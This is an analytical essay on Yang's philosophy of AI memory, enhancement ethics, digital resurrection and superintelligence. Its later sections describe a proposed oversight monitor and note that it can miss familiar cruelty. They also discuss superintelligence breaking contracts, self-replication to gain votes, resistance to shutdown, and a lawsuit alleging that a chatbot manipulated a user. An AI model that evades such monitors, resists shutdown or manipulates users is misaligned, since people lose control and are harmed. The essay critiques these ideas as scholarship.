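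Whether AI has long-term memory depends on the kind of memory. The survey *Rethinking Memory in AI* distinguishes parametric memory, stored in the numerical weights a model acquires in training, from contextual memory, stored as information outside those weights. Parametric memory is long-term, but an ordinary conversation doesn't change it. Many assistants in late 2026 therefore keep notes or transcripts of past sessions. When a user returns, the software searches these records and adds the relevant passages to the model's input, so the model can continue a project from weeks ago.

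Yang's first claim is out of date as a description of what such systems can do. His test was also too strict, because no human remembers every conversation. By his own account, memory is selective, so a system that kept everything would be less like a person.

His case is stronger if long-term memory means being lastingly changed by experience. A saved note doesn't change a model's weights. Training on new material does, but it can destroy what the model learned before, whereas people can usually learn a new song without losing the old ones. *Machine Memory Intelligence* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists this "catastrophic forgetting" among the inherent drawbacks of large models.

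Yang was right about semantic memory, and models have improved further since, although they still sometimes invent facts. His claim about procedural memory has held up poorly for work on computers. Agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) can now complete long programming jobs, and can save and reuse procedures that worked. Physical skills are less reliable. In *AI Meets Brain*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) still named skill acquisition as a direction for future research, and thought work on agents had struggled to incorporate the essentials of human memory.

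Episodic memory is the hardest to judge. Lai and Chen propose a generous test for humans, under which someone has episodic memory if they can encode, store and retrieve information about their own past experiences, by any means, and correctly answer questions about what happened, when and where. They wrote it with aphantasia in mind and don't apply it to machines. An assistant with dated records of its sessions can answer such questions, but it passes only if a session counts as something it *experienced*, which better record-keeping can't settle.

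Yang's standard is higher, because he ties memory to emotion, identity and life. A transcript of the dinner with the friend would have wet content, since it would contain every word of her half-finished stories, but it would also be dry because it would be orderly, durable and easy to search. Nothing in it would matter to the software that stored it, so by Yang's standard an AI with perfect records still doesn't remember. But if remembering requires being alive, AI systems lack episodic memory by definition, and it makes little sense to call this a defect that engineers should fix, as Yang did in 2025.

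## Ethics of data, human enhancement, digital resurrection and superintelligence

In 2019 and 2020, Yang published three papers on the ethics of data and AI alongside his papers on memory. Fudan University lists them in English as "Can Data Bias Be Eliminated?", "An Analysis of Ethical Principle of AI: Based on the Difficult Problem of AI" and "Health QR Code, Human Deep Datafication and Construction of Forgetting Ethic". The titles show which questions he addressed, but his conclusions remain unconfirmed.

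The answer to the first question depends on what counts as bias. If a hospital's records include too few women, staff can collect more data on women. But every dataset also reflects someone's decision about what to measure, and extra data won't remove that, so engineers can solve only part of the problem. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later report on artificial superintelligence (ASI) by a team Yang led, sorts ethical issues by whether engineers can solve them. It lists privacy and value alignment (getting an AI system's goals to match human values) as soluble, and justice and the digital divide as issues that code alone can't settle.

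The second paper appeared when companies and governments were publishing long lists of AI principles, such as fairness and transparency. Its title suggests that Yang judged such principles against hard problems in AI. Six years later, he and his co-authors complained that principles are not legally binding and most frameworks are hard to enforce. They wanted ethicists to move from a "product" mindset to a "practice" mindset, a shift they credited to the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh.

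Health codes were the coloured QR codes that people in China had to show on their phones during the Covid-19 pandemic. A green code let a person into a station or an office, and a red one could mean quarantine. Yang presumably used "deep datafication" to mean that people's movements and health had become data used to decide where they could go. An ethics of forgetting would then specify what the authorities must delete, and when. The codes were abused in June 2022, when officials in Zhengzhou turned those of bank depositors red to stop them from protesting about their frozen savings.

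### *技术有病，我没药* (2021)

Yang wrote *Technology Is Sick, But I Have No Cure* with three other philosophers of technology, Yan Hongxiu, Duan Weiwen and Liu Yongmou. Fudan lists it under Yang's name alone and translates the Chinese title as "Technology is ill, I have no drugs". The better translation used here comes from the Berggruen Institute's *Is Technology a “Smart” Drug?* (2021).

They ask whether technology is a poison or a cure for society. They describe a "rebellion of technology", in which technology no longer needs science to justify it. They also describe a new technological world marked by "knowledge infection", acceleration and deceleration, technological governance, and the design of mind and body. Their examples include mobile phones, sex robots, lotus fruits (presumably those of the *Odyssey*), and the tea of forgetfulness that the dead drink in Chinese folklore.

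It is unclear who wrote which parts. The "rebellion" is probably Liu's theme, since he also published a book called *The Rebellion of Technology* and explained the idea at a Beijing bookshop in September 2021, where he and Duan represented the authors. The passage on drinks of forgetting sounds more like Yang's work, since he published an article that month on the hubris of human enhancement and the "drug of memory".

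### A robotic arm and an incomplete self

Yang's two main concepts in the ethics of enhancement are "incomplete autonomy" and "incomplete identity". Autonomy is the ability to run one's life by one's own reasons. In a 2022 article, Yang argued that memory enhancement leads to a new form of incomplete autonomy. He repeats the claim in one sentence of his 2026 paper on memory but does not define the term. A reasonable reading is that enhanced people still make their own choices, but those choices depend on a drug or device that someone else makes, adjusts and can withdraw.

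A paralysed man with a brain implant, for example, can move a robotic arm. Electrodes pick up signals when he tries to reach for a cup, and software turns them into movement. He chooses to reach, but the software controls how the fingers close, and he could lose the arm if the manufacturer went bankrupt. His autonomy is therefore incomplete, at least if Yang's claim extends from memory to movement. But he has more autonomy than before the operation, when a carer had to hold the cup for him, so "incomplete" describes his dependence and need not imply that he has lost anything.

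Identity is a harder topic, partly because Yang uses two Chinese words for it. In *Brain computer interface, life form, and identity* (2024), he uses 同一性 (sameness) to ask whether the patient is one continuous individual before and after the implant. Yang thinks the technology interrupts that continuity, but he traces much of the worry to a modern assumption that life is continuous. In mythical thinking, he says, interruptions are a genuine part of life. He still accepts that the interruption damages the wholeness of a life, but finds some compensation in training, which lets the body's functions continue.

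In 2025 Yang wrote about 认同, which is closer to identifying with something. He calls identity "complete" when it rests on the cognition and memory of the natural body, and "incomplete" when the motor memory of the technological body shapes it. The patient with the robotic arm perceives that his own arm is useless and the robotic one is useful. Through training he acquires a motor memory of how to move it, and through daily use he learns routines such as drinking from a cup. As he does so, he also reconstructs the older memory of his body.

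The contrast with "complete" identity is a problem because, if training and reconstruction make an identity incomplete, hardly anyone has a complete one. A violinist trains for years until the bow feels like part of her arm, and a stroke can change how someone remembers his own body without any implant. Yang needs to explain what is special about the implant. Dependence on somebody else's software is a good candidate, but he already used that in his point about autonomy.

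### Digital resurrection

Yang's paper *Digital Resurrection* (2024) applies his theory of memory to the use of data and AI to imitate a dead person's voice, speech or appearance. One of his examples is OpenAI's Voice Engine, which can copy a voice from a fifteen-second recording.

Yang starts from the view that the digital agent offers a special form of digital memory. A daughter who talks to a digital version of her father has a new kind of record of him, one that can reply. Yang grants that it can reproduce the father's voice and way of speaking, but denies that it can present his experience of the world. When the father said that the river was cold, he had swum in it, whereas the software produces the same sentence from patterns in recordings and text.

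Yang describes this as a split between language and understanding, because the system speaks fluently without grasping what it says. He cites John Searle, who argued that a computer can manipulate symbols by rules without understanding them. Yang concludes that the digital father can't regenerate meaning. It can recombine what the father said, but any new opinion it produces isn't the father's. Yang also thinks that non-verbal communication goes only one way, so the daughter's tears get no real response. This point may soon be outdated, because software can already react to a face on camera.

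Yang also says that a digital image can build up a whole figure of the dead person but can't establish moral responsibility. He cites an essay on Emmanuel Levinas, for whom another person's face places us under an obligation. In Yang's view, the daughter can't have a moral responsibility towards the face on the screen, even if it looks exactly like her father's.

Yang distinguishes three cases of digital resurrection by who is resurrected. Resurrecting oneself is a form of enhancement, resurrecting a stranger is remembrance, and resurrecting someone close is mourning. The division closely follows Paul Ricoeur, whom Yang cites and who attributed memory to oneself, close relations and others. Yang then asks who the resurrected agent is, who has the digital memory, and who is responsible for the data. If a company used a dead father's voice to sell insurance, the digital father couldn't consent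 or take the blame, so a living person or a firm would have to be responsible.

Yang's argument works best against someone who believes that the father has come back, but mourners needn't believe that. In ancient Confucian sacrifices, the dead ancestor was represented by a living person, who never had the ancestor's experiences either. Tablets later replaced this impersonator, and portraits replaced the tablets. In *From Personator Sacrifice to Digital Sacrifice*, Wang suggests that a robot could be the next step, as a channel for grief and respect within a mourning rite. Wang also warns that the bereaved may become dependent on the robot or treat it as a substitute for the dead.

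Wang isn't replying to Yang, whose own scheme includes mourning, but the objection limits what Yang can conclude. The split between language and understanding is a good reason to deny that digital resurrection restores anyone. Whether it harms or comforts the bereaved is a separate and mostly empirical question.

### From tools to "potential others"

Yang's views on superintelligence extend his earlier criticism of instrumentalism. In *Augmented Intelligence*, Yang (2023) distinguishes two meanings of the term. In the surface meaning, a machine assists a person, which he regards as still treating the machine as a tool. In the deeper meaning, humans and intelligent machines are different species living in symbiosis. He signed the paper as a researcher at both Fudan and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

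He applied this to humanoid robots in March 2025, when he told Xinmin Weekly (2025) that people should treat them as "potential others" and reject a "complete tool theory". He wanted rigid value alignment in a robot's basic ethical settings, but also some room for unsupervised learning and no limits on its capacity to evolve. These aims conflict because a robot that keeps learning may drift from the values its makers fixed. Preventing that drift is one of the main unsolved problems of alignment.

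At the Shanghai Forum session he hosted in April 2025, Yang presented a report he had issued with Liu and Yan, his co-authors from 2021. In *ASI*, subtitled "Minority Report", Yang (2025) takes the minority to be those who think superintelligence is feasible. According to Fudan University's *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity’s Future* (2025), he told the session that people should view superintelligence as "a tangible reality". No superintelligence existed at the time, so he presumably meant that the problem was real. The minority soon grew, and by February 2026 more than 130,000 people had signed an international statement on superintelligence.

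The 2025 report covers technical, philosophical and ethical responses. Yang's team thinks technical responses such as alignment are too obviously a case of "governing technology with technology". The philosophical responses include "Gödel bombs", probably paradoxes meant to stall a hostile system. For ethics, the team recommends virtues of dedication and a new "contractual ethics".

Although Liu was a co-publisher of the report, at the same session he called research on superintelligence a "dangerous fantasy". He dismissed even artificial general intelligence, the supposed step before it, as a marketing ploy, and wanted AI limited to controllable uses. In *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas*, Yang (2026) seems to be replying to Liu, though he refers only to "some scholars". He accepts that media stories about superintelligence can do harm, but thinks that dwelling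 on them distracts from what superintelligence would mean for existence. He is right that hype about a technology doesn't make it impossible. But Liu's case for limits doesn't depend on superintelligence being a fantasy, and is stronger if superintelligence is possible.

In November 2025, Yang argued in the journal *Social Sciences in China* against "continuity theory", the view that narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence are stages of a single progression. He compares AI's development to a rock that has cracked but not yet split, and identifies three breaks in it: AI changes from a tool into an agent, superintelligent agents become knowers in their own right, and existence itself makes a "leap". Smooth technical progress could still produce all three, since a gradual change in degree can end in a change in kind. He objects to inferring from smooth progress that nothing fundamental will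 change.

In the 2026 report, Yang and colleagues use Peter Sloterdijk's theory that people always live in shared "spheres", from the bond between mother and child to whole nations. They call the danger from AI "spherical risk" because they see it as growing within a relationship rather than as a list of possible accidents. Their main case is a 36-year-old American who became attached to Google's Gemini chatbot in August 2025 and killed himself two months later. They treat the chatbot's manipulation of him as established fact, although it was a question to be settled in his father's lawsuit against Google.

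They also advise acting early, and illustrate this with a story from the *Han Feizi*, a Chinese classic. The physician Bian Que warns a duke three times as a disease moves from his skin to his muscles and then his stomach. The duke ignores him, and Bian Que flees once the disease reaches the marrow. By analogy, ethical guidelines may be enough while an AI risk is small, but later stages call for regulation and finally the law. This approach is sensible for slow dangers such as emotional dependence, but it fits less well with Yang's own theory of ruptures, because a sudden break might give no early warning signs.

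### Faust, Hobbes and Rawls

In the June 2025 interview with Zhou, Yang said that he wanted a "human-oriented, rather than human-centered" view of people and superintelligence. He didn't define either term. "Human-oriented" may translate 以人为本, a common political phrase about putting people first. On that reading, humans needn't rank above every other being, but any arrangement with superintelligence has to serve them. In the booklet *放心与放大*, Yang and his co-authors state a similar aim, that AI should reassure people and amplify them.

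Yang compared the relationship between people and superintelligence to Faust's contract with the devil. According to the 2026 report, Faust gives up his soul for supernatural power, and people may give up their claim to independent judgement and moral agency for productivity, accurate predictions and an illusory freedom from responsibility. The story works better as a warning than as a model, because Goethe's Faust escapes the devil only when angels carry off his soul. People who sign a contract with a superintelligence can't count on rescue by a third party stronger than both sides.

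Yang hoped to construct a more hopeful model, a concept of "human-machine symbiosis", from the ideas of the political philosophers Thomas Hobbes and John Rawls. Hobbes imagined people escaping a violent state of nature by agreeing to obey a sovereign, and Yang wanted to keep the "positive elements" of his thought. Rawls held that fair principles are those people would choose without knowing their own place in society. Yang noted that Rawls had not dealt with technology.

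By 2026 this had become "intelligent-contract ethics". Yang and colleagues call an agreement made out of necessity a negative contract, note that a state may leave one once it is strong enough, and propose a positive contract instead. Yang presented the idea at the Shanghai Forum in April 2026. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Fudan Think Tank Report Intelligent-Contract Ethics* (2026) describes a contract that all parties can always renegotiate as equals.

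The team has also designed a procedure for it. A monitor measures how badly the AI's current model predicts each piece of its input, subtracts the error of a reference model, and adds up the differences:

F = Σ (L_current − L_reference)

Here L is the prediction error, or loss. If F exceeds a threshold set by humans, the system stops acting automatically and a second module looks for conflicting rules, such as "break down the door to save someone" and "respect private property". The module uses a logic with four truth values, so it can mark a statement as both true and false without failing. It then sends a plain-language account to a committee that includes philosophers, lawyers and AI scientists, whose ruling becomes a new rule for the system.

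The team aims to catch more than 90 per cent of moral conflicts this way, but F measures how unfamiliar an input is to the model, so it could flag an unusual dialect and miss a familiar kind of cruelty. The formalism may come more from Qiu Dejun of Lanzhou University, a member of the writing team, than from Yang. In *Formalization of Dynamic Contract Ethics for Superintelligence*, Qiu and Li (2026) had already tried to turn the 2025 proposal into logic.

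### Can a covenant bind a much stronger party?

Hobbes and Rawls both assumed that the parties to a social contract were roughly equal. Hobbes thought even the weakest person could kill the strongest, by stealth or with allies, so everyone had a reason to make peace. Rawls thought questions of justice arise among people none of whom can dominate the rest. Hobbes's sovereign is much stronger than his subjects, but he isn't a party to their covenant and so can't break it. A superintelligence would by definition be far more capable than people, so neither theory explains why a superintelligence should keep its word.

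Yang and colleagues see part of the difficulty. They imagine a society in which some people refuse AI enhancement and live in "ecological reserves", but each still has a vote equal to a superintelligence's on any change to the contract. They argue that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command from the strong to the weak. A superintelligence would have no reason to obey a human command, because humans couldn't enforce it.

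This is a good argument for why humans would want equal votes, but it gives a superintelligence no reason to grant them. It is also unclear how to count the votes. The 2025 report lists self-replication among the risks, and a system that can copy itself a million times might claim a million votes. Equality also conflicts with giving the human committee the last word, as the team does by calling it the "supreme" authority on ethical conflicts.

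Strong parties sometimes keep agreements with weak ones. A superintelligence might cooperate while it still needed people to build its data centres, though that need could fade. It might also keep its word because it valued doing so. That motive would last longer, but its makers would first have to instil it through alignment, the technical approach Yang wanted to go beyond. A covenant could still set terms and a way to revise them, but it couldn't give the superintelligence a motive to keep them.

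A contract might be more useful against the companies that own the systems, because courts can still enforce one against a company. Gu and Zhao (2026), writing in the journal that published Yang's reply to the sceptics, see the greatest danger in the power of a few technology monopolies. They call for political checks such as open-source audits and democratic governance. Yang and colleagues partly agree. They describe superintelligent systems controlled by multinational companies as an "algorithmic Leviathan", and want contracts that let the public hold owners and developers to account.

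### An AI that shuts down with its companion

Yang ends his 2026 paper on memory with his most hopeful picture of superintelligence. He first imagines an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that pursues its goals without limit and leaves human memory in fragments. He then offers a gentler ending, in which memory has a dimension of life and the ASI can understand human beings and live alongside them. When its human companion dies, the ASI can choose to shut down slowly too, like a setting sun. The fear surrounding forced shutdown would then disappear.

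This ending is imagined, and Yang proposes no way to build such a system. His paper on digital resurrection cites Elliott Thornley's work on designing a capable agent that won't resist being switched off, so he knew of the technical problem. That problem is hardest when people want to stop a machine that still has goals to pursue. In Yang's scene the human is already dead and the machine wants to stop, so nobody has to overcome its resistance.
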